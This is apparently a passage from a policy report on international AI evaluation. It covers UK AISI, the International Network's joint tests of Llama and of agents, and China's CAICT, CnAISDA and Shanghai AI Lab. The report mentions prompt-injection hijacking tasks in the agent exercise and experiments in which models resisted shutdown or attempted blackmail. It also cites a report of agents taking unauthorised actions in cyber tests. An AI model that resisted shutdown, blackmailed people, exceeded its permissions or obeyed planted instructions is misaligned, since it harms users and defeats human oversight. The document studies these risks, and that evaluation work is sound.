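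The change probably made the institute both easier and harder for China to deal with. Leaving out bias and free speech lost little, because London and Beijing were never likely to agree on them. But the institute also moved closer to the armed forces and the intelligence services. It works with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) criticised the turn towards defence because advanced models have security weaknesses of their own. A Chinese engineer would have the simpler objection that anything she told UK AISI about a flaw in a Chinese model might reach British intelligence.

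In his letter, Kyle also instructed UK AISI to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The institute would therefore examine Chinese models whether or not anyone in China cooperated.

### Why other governments listen

UK AISI cannot force a company to hand over a model, but companies give it access to leading models before release. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) reported that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and credited the rigour of its tests for developers' continued cooperation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere have agreements with Britain that commit them to work with the institute. UK AISI also has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, Microsoft.

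Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, suggest another reason for this access. The companies have offices in Britain and the United States, so these two governments can put pressure on them. Both explanations are probably right, and either one implies that a small country that copied UK AISI's methods perfectly would still not get access to the models.

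The institute is also better funded than most of its peers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (CSIS, 2024) that most of the institutes had about $10 million a year and that even the more established ones employed only 20 to 30 people. UK AISI had about $65 million. It now has £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing.

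The institute's published software may matter more in the long run. Inspect is a free toolkit that sends test questions to a model, handles errors and records what happened. Governments, companies and universities around the world use it, and it is as easy to download in Beijing as in Ottawa. A laboratory that runs its tests in Inspect keeps its records in a form that other users can read, which makes it much easier to find out why two results differ.

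Most of the models UK AISI gets early access to come from American-owned companies, so the institute has a strong reason to avoid any dealings with China that would alarm those companies or the US government.

### The same test, three answers

Ten governments and the European Union signed a statement in Seoul in May 2024 that led to the Network. Germany and Italy signed but now take part only through the EU, and Kenya joined after the signing. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The Network had no secretariat or formal voting rules, so by default its members acted by consensus or joined only the activities that interested them.

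*A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AISI, 2024) describes a trial that the American, British and Singaporean institutes had already run for that first meeting. All three tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from the American company Meta, to see whether they would get the same results. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text. Both tests were too easy to reveal much about the model.

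They didn't. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for mathematics and, for reading, an F1 score, which combines the precision of the answers with how much of the correct answer they include.

| Institute | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Reading (SQuAD2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

In mathematics, the American and Singaporean scores were 6.5 points apart, although both teams had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The three institutes exchanged code and logs, read the model's answers together, and found that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning and used different methods to extract its final answer. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to within a fraction of a point of the American one.

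The gap in reading had a different cause. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. Nobody had made a mistake, but the Americans had measured what the model could do with expert help, while the British had measured something closer to what it does for an ordinary user. Testers have to decide which of these to measure before they can agree on a result, and on a dangerous task the choice could determine whether a model looks safe.

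Staff from the three institutes met weekly during the trial, the kind of regular contact that Cross looks for in an expert community. Singapore's institute also let its partners see that its first result was wrong, and published both figures.

### Testing agents in nine languages

The Network ran a second exercise in February 2025 to test how well models follow safety rules in different languages. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it and six other members took part. The United States did not take part in this exercise or in the third and largest one, which the Network published in July 2025.

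The third exercise covered agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a web browser. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which the institutes prepared in English and translated into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore's institute ran the tasks on two models, a larger one with closed weights (Model A) and a smaller one with open weights (Model B). The tools were simulated, so no agent could send real money or emails.

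The tasks came in three forms:

- A user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passes only if it refuses outright.
- A user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page contains a hidden instruction, as in CAISI's hijacking tests. The agent passes if it does not carry out the hidden instruction.
- A user's request is harmless but vague or risky. The agent might have to email one of several people with the same name, or post a batch of tweets, one of which contains a password. It should ask for clarification or leave out the password.

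Model A passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, with an average of 46%. Model B passed between 14% and 35%, with an average of 23%. Even the best of these results was lower than the result for the worst category in the previous exercise, which tested conversation without tools, although the models and tasks were different. Results were slightly better in English overall, but only because of Model A.

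These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were. On the vague requests, an agent also failed if it could not use the tools, so the pass rate measures competence as well as safety. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in some execution failure. Each model attempted the tasks only once in each language, and a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks.

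The institutes also tested whether AI models could mark the attempts. Two other models judged every attempt, and people who knew the language judged it separately. One AI judge disagreed with the people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. In one case, both classified a request for an agent to transfer money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The AI judges were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin.

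The people also disagreed among themselves. They could not always say whether an agent should send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, or whether unblocking a website is unsafe. Officials from friendly democracies needed long discussions to settle such cases. Chinese and American officials would probably disagree about more of them, including the website case.

In a separate part of the exercise, the British, Australian and EU testers gave two open models 119 hacking puzzles, varying one setting at a time. The choice of puzzle set affected the success rate far more than anything else. Changing the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference, and the models solved almost no extra puzzles when the limit on the text they could process was doubled from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words). The testers ran one of the two puzzle sets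 with software that CAISI had written, although CAISI did not take part.

The temperature setting controls how random a model's output is. Seah and colleagues report that raising it hurt Model E's performance and left Model F's largely unaffected. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports the reverse. Seah and colleagues' full report is more likely to be right because it has the detailed results, but an outsider cannot easily check because the Network did not name the models. Withholding the names may have kept companies from taking offence, but it also prevents any laboratory outside the Network, including a Chinese one, from repeating the work.

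### Agreed practices and open questions

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and removed "safety" from the Network's name, as the British and American governments had already done with their own institutes. According to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (UK government), Britain also became the Network's coordinator. The coordinator cannot give other members orders, but UK AISI now leads drafting of the Network's guidance.

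In February 2026, the members published eight agreed practices and five open questions in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. One of the practices is that "evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable". Others are to decide the purpose of a test in advance, report how uncertain the result is, and allow for different languages and cultures. One open question is "What information should be shared, and what should not?", so the members had not agreed on how much they would have to reveal for others to repeat their tests.

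Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, except for sensitive material such as test questions on biological weapons and successful ways around a model's safeguards. That advice is sensible, but it means outsiders will find it hardest to repeat the tests that matter most for security.

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first full guidance, *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). It covers tests scored by a program or an AI model, and much of it deals with problems that came up in the joint exercises. It advises testers to keep full logs, record whether a model's safeguards were on, run each question several times and check AI judges' scores against human ones. It also advises them to use 70–80% of the questions to find the best instructions for the model and keep the other 20–30%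 for the final score. Otherwise they might tune the instructions to the questions used for that score.

The guidance does not cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, how a model tends to behave, or how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow it exactly, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model was too dangerous to release.

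On the four-level scale, the Network's members have therefore agreed on words and on part of what they need for comparable measurements. They have no common thresholds. Adan and colleagues had advised them not to seek any, because deciding how much risk to accept depends more on values than on evidence. The Network also has not committed its members to act on a result. The European Union is the member most likely to turn these methods into obligations, since its AI Office is also a regulator. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for valid and reproducible evaluations.

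The guidance also reflects American influence. It builds on a NIST draft, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that the February list reflected many of CAISI's efforts. The notice included promoting practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" among CAISI's reasons for taking part.

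### Should China join?

A Chinese delegate reading that notice would take it as a reason to stay away. The notice is also the clearest sign that the United States would oppose inviting China. But the American position in 2026 does not settle whether admitting China would be a good idea.

One argument for admitting China to the Network is that it is among the few countries developing AI close to the frontier, and a cyber attack or a pathogen designed with a Chinese model could do harm anywhere. Methods that only ten friendly members use will not apply to Chinese developers. Adan and colleagues add that a wider membership would give the Network more legitimacy and make countries less likely to adopt incompatible rules. When they wrote, China had no official institute to invite. It now has CnAISDA, which reduces that obstacle but increases the risk that two groups of institutes will develop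 separate methods.

An institute that finds something alarming in a model could also warn other members before they have access to it, giving them time to prepare. The benefit of including China is smaller because British and American testers can download most leading Chinese models on the day of release. It would be larger for models that Chinese companies keep closed or hold back, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. A few weeks' notice of a model that writes working attack code would help the people who have to repair the software. But a Chinese institute seems unlikely to give foreign governments such notice about a Chinese company's model, given that CAISI has used its own findings to rank Chinese models.

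The case against admitting China rests partly on security. To test whether a model can help with a cyber attack or a weapon, an institute needs to know how such attacks and weapons work, and some of that knowledge is classified. Adan and colleagues suggest that even among the current members, only those that already exchange intelligence should share methods for such tests. So membership alone would not give China this material, but the other members would be more careful about what they said to the whole group.

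Testers could also leak dangerous knowledge, less obviously, by sharing their methods for elicitation, which means getting the best performance from a model. These methods can make a model more useful for any purpose. In the 2024 trial, the American team wrote better instructions for Llama and raised its reading score well above the scores its partners obtained. Sharing such instructions for reading comprehension raises little concern, but sharing the equivalent for malware design could help attackers.

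Finally, members might become less candid. Companies hand over unreleased models voluntarily, and they may stop if they expect the results to be shared more widely. The institutes may also become less willing to admit their own mistakes. Singapore's testers admitted to allies that their first score was more than six points too low. They might not have told a rival government, especially one with an interest in showing that foreign tests of its models were unreliable.

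This last objection is the most serious, because admitting China on badly designed terms could damage cooperation that already works. Even if members can protect their secrets, no rule can make people admit their mistakes. But this is a reason not to include China in everything, and it doesn't rule out cooperation on particular subjects.

### What rivals can safely share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the most careful account of which subjects rivals could work on together. They assess four areas of research against four dangers of any joint project. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

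They think that one of the easier areas is verification, which means finding ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. This research does little to make models more capable, but it has its own dangers. Inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security, and a country that helped design a checking device might build in a way to cheat it. Developing the device in the open, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, would reduce the second danger.

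The other easier area is protocols, meaning written procedures and good practice. The experts mostly write down what both sides already know, so there is little to leak. The main worry is political, because governments often push for international standards that favour their own companies.

Shared infrastructure is harder to cooperate on because a jointly owned computing centre could train dangerous models as well as test safe ones, although testing software such as Inspect carries much less risk. Evaluations are also harder, because of elicitation and because tests of cyber attacks and weapons involve secrets. Bucknall and colleagues see safer subjects within evaluation, including tests in several languages, tests for false or biased answers, and research on what makes a test reliable.

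Some of the Network's own work is safe to share with rivals, and some is not. Its guidance is a public protocol, so Chinese testers can already read and use it. By staying outside, they miss the chance to object to drafts and to take part in joint debugging, such as the work that explained the mathematics scores in 2024. Including a Chinese team in that work would have been harmless, since the model was open, the questions were public and the fault lay in the software settings. Joint work on how to draw out a model's full ability in a biology test would not be harmless. Rivals can therefore share most of what makes a measurement reliable, but much less of what is needed to measure the worst dangers.

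The United States drew such a line in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union the basic design of the locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. Both countries wanted to avoid an accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

### Partial membership

Adan and colleagues propose three grades of membership. Core members would vote, lead working groups and see everything the Network shares. Associate members would join working groups and see selected material, but would not vote. Observers, which could be organisations or individual experts, would take part only in particular projects. China's government could become an associate, or the Network could avoid the question of government membership by inviting a few Chinese scientists or institutions as observers, such as the Shanghai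 AI Lab, which has built widely used testing software. Britain did something similar at Bletchley, where it invited Chinese officials to only some meetings.

Associate status would bring in people with authority, but Beijing might see a seat without a vote as an insult, particularly if Kenya could vote. Observers would be easier to invite and to drop. They would also have less influence at home, unless they came from a body as close to the government as CAICT, in which case the security objections would apply again.

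A short project with a fixed end would be the least risky way to begin, and the Mandarin results from 2025 would make a good subject. Both AI judges were stricter than the human markers in that language, contrary to the general pattern. A Chinese institute could mark the same attempts again to help find out whether the AI judges or the human markers had erred. The Network would have to name the models and release the logs, but the fraud and privacy tasks came mostly from public sources and contain nothing of military value.

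If the United States refused to take part, the others could still go ahead, since members have run two of their three joint tests without it. But the project would then show only that China can work with America's allies.

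## China: CAICT and its partner institutes

China has no single body like UK AISI, so a foreign government seeking a Chinese partner would have to choose among several institutes. CAICT has the closest ties to officials. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes it as a leading think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The ministry wants Chinese industry to grow, so CAICT mostly treats safety as something that factories, banks and hospitals need before they can rely on AI.

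### How CAICT works

CAICT publishes reports, tests models, drafts standards and runs an industry alliance. Its reports include a 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI, a 2022 safety framework and a 2024 study of risk governance. The latest, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), advises companies on how to manage risk, from a model's development to its everyday use, but has no legal force.

CAICT's main test is the alliance's AI Safety Benchmark, which it built with more than 30 other organisations. The benchmark contains over a million test items and more than 20 methods of attack. The original version covered forbidden content, data security and social ethics. Version 2.0 has five parts: content, protection, applications, particular settings and frontier risks. One set of over 15,000 items tests whether models that write code will follow malicious instructions in nine programming languages. CAICT has also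 reported that language models make things up more than 10% of the time, and models that also handle images more than 30% of the time.

Foreign testers would find these results hard to use. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the quality and nature of Chinese institutes' evaluations were sometimes unclear. CAICT acknowledges that the industry has no authoritative common test and that results from different institutions are difficult to compare. The American, British and Singaporean institutes had the same difficulty when they tested Llama in 2024, but they published their mismatched scores and traced the causes.

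CAICT leads work on an industry standard for how organisations should manage AI risks. It also keeps a database where security companies and independent hackers can report flaws in AI systems. In July 2025 it launched a safety initiative for open-source models with the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, the British Standards Institution and the Chinese company Ant Group, according to City News Service's *Open source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025). British and Chinese standards writers can evidently work together on general principles, even though China is outside the Network.

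CAICT reaches companies through the AI Industry Alliance. It runs the alliance's secretariat, and its president, Yu Xiaohui, is the alliance's secretary-general. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reported on the alliance's February 2026 meeting in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026), when the alliance had 1,439 member organisations and had published 58 technical specifications in the previous year. A former vice minister chaired its strategic committee. At the meeting, a serving MIIT official set out the government's priorities, which were mostly about chips, industrial models and extending influence abroad through bodies such as the UN and BRICS, but also included stronger self-regulation by industry.

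Industry self-regulation in China can form the basis of later law. In 2019 and 2020, CAICT officials led working groups within the alliance that made recommendations and wrote a joint pledge for companies. Singer reports that this work became the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Both rules, however, dealt with what people see online, which the Communist Party already wanted to control. They show that the alliance can supply detailed rules for a problem the government has recognised, but not that it can persuade the government to recognise a new one.

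### The 2024 safety commitments

In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies accepted voluntary commitments on the safety of their most advanced models. Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only one from mainland China, although the organisers had approached others. Seven months later, CAICT published a Chinese set of commitments through the alliance, and 17 companies signed it, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu.

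The table compares the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) with the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Both sets of commitments include red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-team models for "severe and novel threats"; assess risk before release and, where appropriate, during training | Red-team models before each release or update; test reasoning and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law |
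| Limits | Set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and explain them | Set "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Crossing a limit | Do not develop or deploy the model if safeguards cannot bring the risk back below the threshold | Have procedures for identifying and reducing risks |
| Responsibility | Assign roles and resources | Name a leader and set up specialist teams |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | Detect poisoned training data, encrypt users' data, test infrastructure for weaknesses and plan for emergencies |
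| Open-source models | No separate promise | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" |
| Openness | Publish a safety framework by the next summit; tell the public what models can and cannot do; share more with trusted bodies, including the home government | Disclose safety measures; tell the public what models can and cannot do |
| Outside scrutiny | Explain what part governments, academics and others play | Accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", with no procedure |
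| Research | Study risks to society; help with the world's greatest challenges | Study bias and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots; help with society's most pressing challenges |

Singer concludes that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one directly, because some of the wording is identical, and that seems right. The two sets of commitments share many words and some safety practices, but the second and third rows show a more important difference over thresholds. Companies that signed in Seoul promised to name a point at which they would stop, while those that signed the Chinese text could choose any baseline they thought realistic and did not say what they would do if a model failed to meet it.

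Singer suggests that Chinese officials, who were trying to revive the economy, might have seen red lines as too restrictive. The Chinese text also has strengths. It covers data and infrastructure in more detail, and it mentions open-source models, which most leading Chinese companies publish and the Seoul signatories did not treat separately.

The Seoul organisers had spoken to Chinese companies, so the borrowed wording may be more than imitation. Singer thinks Beijing habitually starts its own version of a foreign idea first, so that the idea has Chinese roots. For example, China launched the Global AI Governance Initiative about two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. If he is right, the absence of Chinese signatures on a foreign document is weak evidence of whether Chinese companies will accept its contents.

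In July 2025, CAICT and its partners issued a revised text, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). They added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and rewrote the sixth to cover the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios", dropping the earlier phrase about uncontrollable elements. They did not add thresholds. CnAISDA's members issued this version in their own name, without listing companies. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that DeepSeek was absent from the second round.

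### What companies have disclosed

According to CAICT, 22 companies had signed the original commitments by January 2026. By July 2025, 18 of them had described how they were carrying out the commitments. CAICT counted 43 examples, such as a safety team's structure, a red-teaming method or an emergency plan. This is an average of fewer than three per company, and each company could choose what to show. CAICT has said that testing could verify such disclosures, which suggests that nobody had yet checked them systematically.

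Two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed the Seoul commitments around the Paris summit of February 2025. AI Frontiers reported later that year that compliance was patchy everywhere and that none of the Chinese signatories had kept their promises.

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, has since looked for published safety test results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, SemiAnalysis could match a published result to a specific model in only 31 cases. For nine models, or 1.1% of the total, the result was available by the day of release. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

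The count shows how little an outsider can learn about the companies' testing, but they may have done more in private. It gives a minor variant of a model the same weight as a flagship. It also goes back to 2021, long before any of the companies had made a commitment, so the total could hide a recent improvement. Without a similar count for American companies, nobody can tell how unusual the Chinese figures are.

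Seven of the nine companies, all but Moonshot and StepFun, were among the first to sign the Chinese commitments. They promised to test their models and describe the models' limitations, but not to publish scores, so they did not break their word by keeping results private. If CAICT wanted foreign laboratories to trust Chinese testing, a promise to publish results with each major release would do more than another general principle.

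### How CnAISDA came about

The China AI Safety and Development Association grew out of the work of a few well-connected experts. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and has warned that AI could eliminate humanity. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has briefed the UN Security Council on AI. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, became the association's main public advocate.

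Singer and colleagues trace the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute to the Bletchley summit, where Chinese delegates saw Britain and the United States announce theirs. In June 2024, Chinese scientists on a conference panel in Beijing welcomed a suggestion that China should have one. A month later, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and some claimed that title on new websites.

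The government avoided choosing a winner by accepting a network. Its eight founding members are:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which are research institutes
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under MIIT.

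CCID is the surprising member, because it had done little work on AI safety and part of its work serves the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been included to provide administrative support, or to argue for industrial development among people more concerned with safety.

The association became public just before the Paris summit. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), published on 6 February, described it as China's attempt to join the group of institutes that had excluded the country. The association launched at a side event during the summit. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended the summit as Xi Jinping's special envoy. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, a first-hand account, describes the official delegation as low-key and the new association as one of the main points of interest on the Chinese side.

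At the launch, the founders circulated a document that made the UN the centre of AI governance but also gave national safety institutes an active role. This was a notable concession, because Beijing usually prefers to work through the UN. In the English version, the founders proposed to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls for early warnings about such systems but does not mention thresholds. The difference may just be loose translation, but a foreign reader would think the Chinese institutes had offered to agree on a limit.

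"Safety" comes before "development" in the English name and after it in the Chinese one. The Chinese name also uses the word for "network", which is more accurate than "association".

### A network, not a laboratory

CnAISDA does not test models. In 2025 it had no staff, budget or research team of its own, and its website was only in English. Some of its members run tests as separate institutes, and would do so without it. A foreign government that asked CnAISDA for a second opinion on a model would in effect be asking Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT or another member.

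Most of the association's visible work has been meetings. On 26 July 2025 it hosted the session on AI development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Yao and three foreign Turing Award winners took part. CAICT, Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Lab and CCID launched the revised safety commitments there.

At the next year's conference, on 18 July 2026, it held a closed-door evening discussion on testing, standards and cooperation. More than 70 people attended, including delegation members from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reports that Yao named three dangers: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of people's ability to think. He argued that countries should build trust through open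 methods, shared standards and tests that others can repeat. The Network's members had agreed on much the same principle five months earlier.

Speakers also presented Tsinghua's work on safety tests and a scale for rating how well organisations manage AI safety. These meetings give specialists from rival countries the informal contact that Cross considers important, but only for one evening a year. The participants announced no joint test.

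### Who writes the framework

Bodies other than CAICT led the work on China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which foreign analysts often cite as evidence of what the government thinks. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the first version, the *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, in September 2024 to put the Global AI Governance Initiative into practice. China's national computer emergency response centre led the second version, of September 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator.

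Neither version of the framework is a law. Both set out risks and recommended measures, and a company cannot be fined simply for departing from them. TC260's later guideline on the ethics and safety of AI applications has a similar status, and the World Internet Conference (2026) quotes its description as a "principle-based and reference technical document". Such texts can still matter because officials may turn parts of them into binding standards.

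The binding requirements are narrower. Under rules from July 2023, developers of public chatbots and image generators must register with the government. *AI Safety in China*, a review of 2024 by the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, counts 302 systems registered by the end of that year and compares the process to a licensing regime. But the required tests deal with forbidden content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. China can therefore stop a product from reaching the public, which CAISI and UK AISI cannot do, but it has used that power mainly to control what models output.

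### Shanghai AI Lab's tests and a new state benchmark

The Chinese work closest to UK AISI's is at Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory that also builds its own models. In July 2025 it published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI. The framework has "yellow lines", which give early warning, and "red lines", beyond which a developer should suspend a model's development or release. It thus includes the stopping point that CAICT had left out of its commitments, although no company has to observe it.

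The laboratory also tested Chinese and foreign models against this framework and published the results. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese testers had previously paid little attention to dangers such as strategic deception or help with chemical and biological weapons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the Shanghai work as bringing Chinese testing closer to British and American testing in both subject and method. The testers used Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software.

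This is the clearest case of one side adopting the other's technical method. Chinese specialists used a free tool because they found it useful, without a treaty or joint project. Sharing the tool removes one of the obstacles that spoiled earlier comparisons, though it doesn't prove that the Chinese and British results would match.

In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo says the laboratory may be China's most technically capable evaluator. But he notes that it competes with the companies whose models it might judge, and that there is little public evidence that it can demand a model before release or that regulators act on its findings.

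In July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, an MIIT institute, announced a new safety benchmark. The centre was recruiting companies and experts to help build it, Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The benchmark would cover 31 risks and evaluate models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Its designers would combine automated stress tests with human checks.

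Chen reports no role for CAICT, even though it and the research centre both belong to MIIT. CAICT already had a benchmark with a section on frontier risks, and in February its president had listed a national testing platform among the alliance's goals for the year. The research centre justified its project by saying that existing frameworks did not meet the need. MIIT may want two sets of tests for different purposes, or the two institutes may be competing for the same job. Either way, a foreign laboratory cannot assume that CAICT's tests match China's official ones. The six headings suggest that the centre was thinking more about the reliability and content of products than about weapons or loss of control.

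### Do they bring ideas in or represent the state abroad?

On one view, these institutes carry foreign ideas about extreme risks into the Chinese state, and the order of events gives this some support. Xue chaired the government advisory body that published ethical norms in 2021 calling for AI to remain under human control. This was two years before Bletchley, so he was not simply repeating what foreign governments wanted to hear. Yao, Zeng and others then signed international warnings in 2023 and 2024. In April 2025, after a study session on AI, the Party's Politburo spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response.

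CAICT's 2026 report is also evidence that Chinese and Western specialists are reading the same research. Haas thought such shared knowledge was one of the ways an expert community would bring governments closer. The report describes experiments in which OpenAI's o3 resisted being shut down and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail. It recommends testing methods from Apollo Research, a London-based evaluator, and advises companies to decide how much risk they will accept, using OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as the example.

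CAICT and its partner institutes do not always closely read the work they cite. CAICT's report cites the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework but describes the risk categories and release rule of the 2023 version, which OpenAI had since changed. Most of the report is about ordinary commercial problems such as false answers, stolen data and unlabelled AI content. It discusses AI that might surpass human intelligence only briefly, in a sentence on superintelligence research and in its closing paragraph.

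British findings also reach the Chinese debate. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary that a Tsinghua research centre published in August 2026, opens with UK AISI's report of 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during cyber tests. But the agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the finding was convenient for a Chinese author. It would be stronger evidence of influence if Chinese commentators gave as much attention to foreign findings about Chinese models.

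The other view is that the institutes mainly represent the state abroad. This fits most of the facts about CnAISDA. It launched in Paris, its website was only in English, and Tsinghua's account of the 2026 meeting describes it as "representing China". In her article announcing it, Fu defended open-source models, in which Chinese companies are strong, against the warnings of Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI scientist. Singer and colleagues believe the experts' concern is sincere, but still think the government backed the association mostly because it wanted a part in international discussions.

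Evidence from inside China supports this. People close to the regulators told Alvin Graylin, who also wrote for the Asia Society collection, that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Developers treated it as rule-following, and few worried about loss of control. Triolo came back from the same conference more hopeful. He called Xi's remarks on safety there groundbreaking, and reported a leading safety researcher's joke that they "could have been written by me". Both accounts could be right if experts have influenced leaders' statements but regulators have not yet changed what they check.

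That seems the best reading of the evidence so far. Frontier risks now appear in speeches, reports, voluntary commitments and some laboratory tests, but not in the registration process, through which the Chinese state imposes requirements on companies. There is also no clear example of the experts persuading the government to accept a burden it had previously refused. Kalish reached a similar conclusion about the years before 2025.

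Representing the state abroad could still help the experts at home. Singer and colleagues argue that the successful launch in Paris gave CnAISDA's members more political standing, which they could use in debates over Chinese regulation. Officials who want China to have a voice among the safety institutes also need people who can discuss AI safety seriously, and those people tend to worry about it. The clearest sign that the experts had influenced regulation would be a change to the registration tests, such as a requirement to measure how much a model helps with cyber attacks or biological weapons.

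Until then, foreign institutes face China's version of the gap between expertise and authority. Shanghai AI Lab is the most natural partner for a joint test, because it has the skills and already uses compatible software. CAICT is better placed to take the result to the ministry. CnAISDA could bring them together, but one of its members, BAAI, has been on a US trade blacklist since March 2025, so American officials may prefer to deal with the other institutes separately. The test could focus on people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks, since Graylin concluded from the 2026 conference that joint work against them may stand a better chance in China than proposals about loss of control.

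## How each side's documents word the danger of losing control of AI

In November 2023, the American and Chinese governments both signed a text containing a sentence about the danger of losing control of AI. By October 2026, their technical bodies had described the danger separately, in texts that share some words but differ in which events would count as loss of control.

### From Bletchley to "control incidents"

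The declaration that the UK government published after the Bletchley summit calls this danger "unintended issues of control". The phrase could mean a chatbot that ignores an instruction or a system that nobody can switch off, and this vagueness probably made the declaration easier to sign. The signatories also encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure and reduce problems of control.

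CAICT was more specific in a report on large models later that month. According to Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), CAICT also linked loss of control to the difficulty of predicting a model's abilities before training. It cited researchers' warnings that a powerful enough model might "surpass human intelligence and become the dominant force on Earth".

In a June 2024 report on Fangsheng, its system for testing large models, CAICT called the hidden risks of AI a "sword of Damocles" and cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton on the danger of AI "taking over". Elmgren and Guest write in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that CAICT used Hinton's concern to explain why China needed a system of evaluations. CAICT was citing a foreign scientist to support a service it provides itself.

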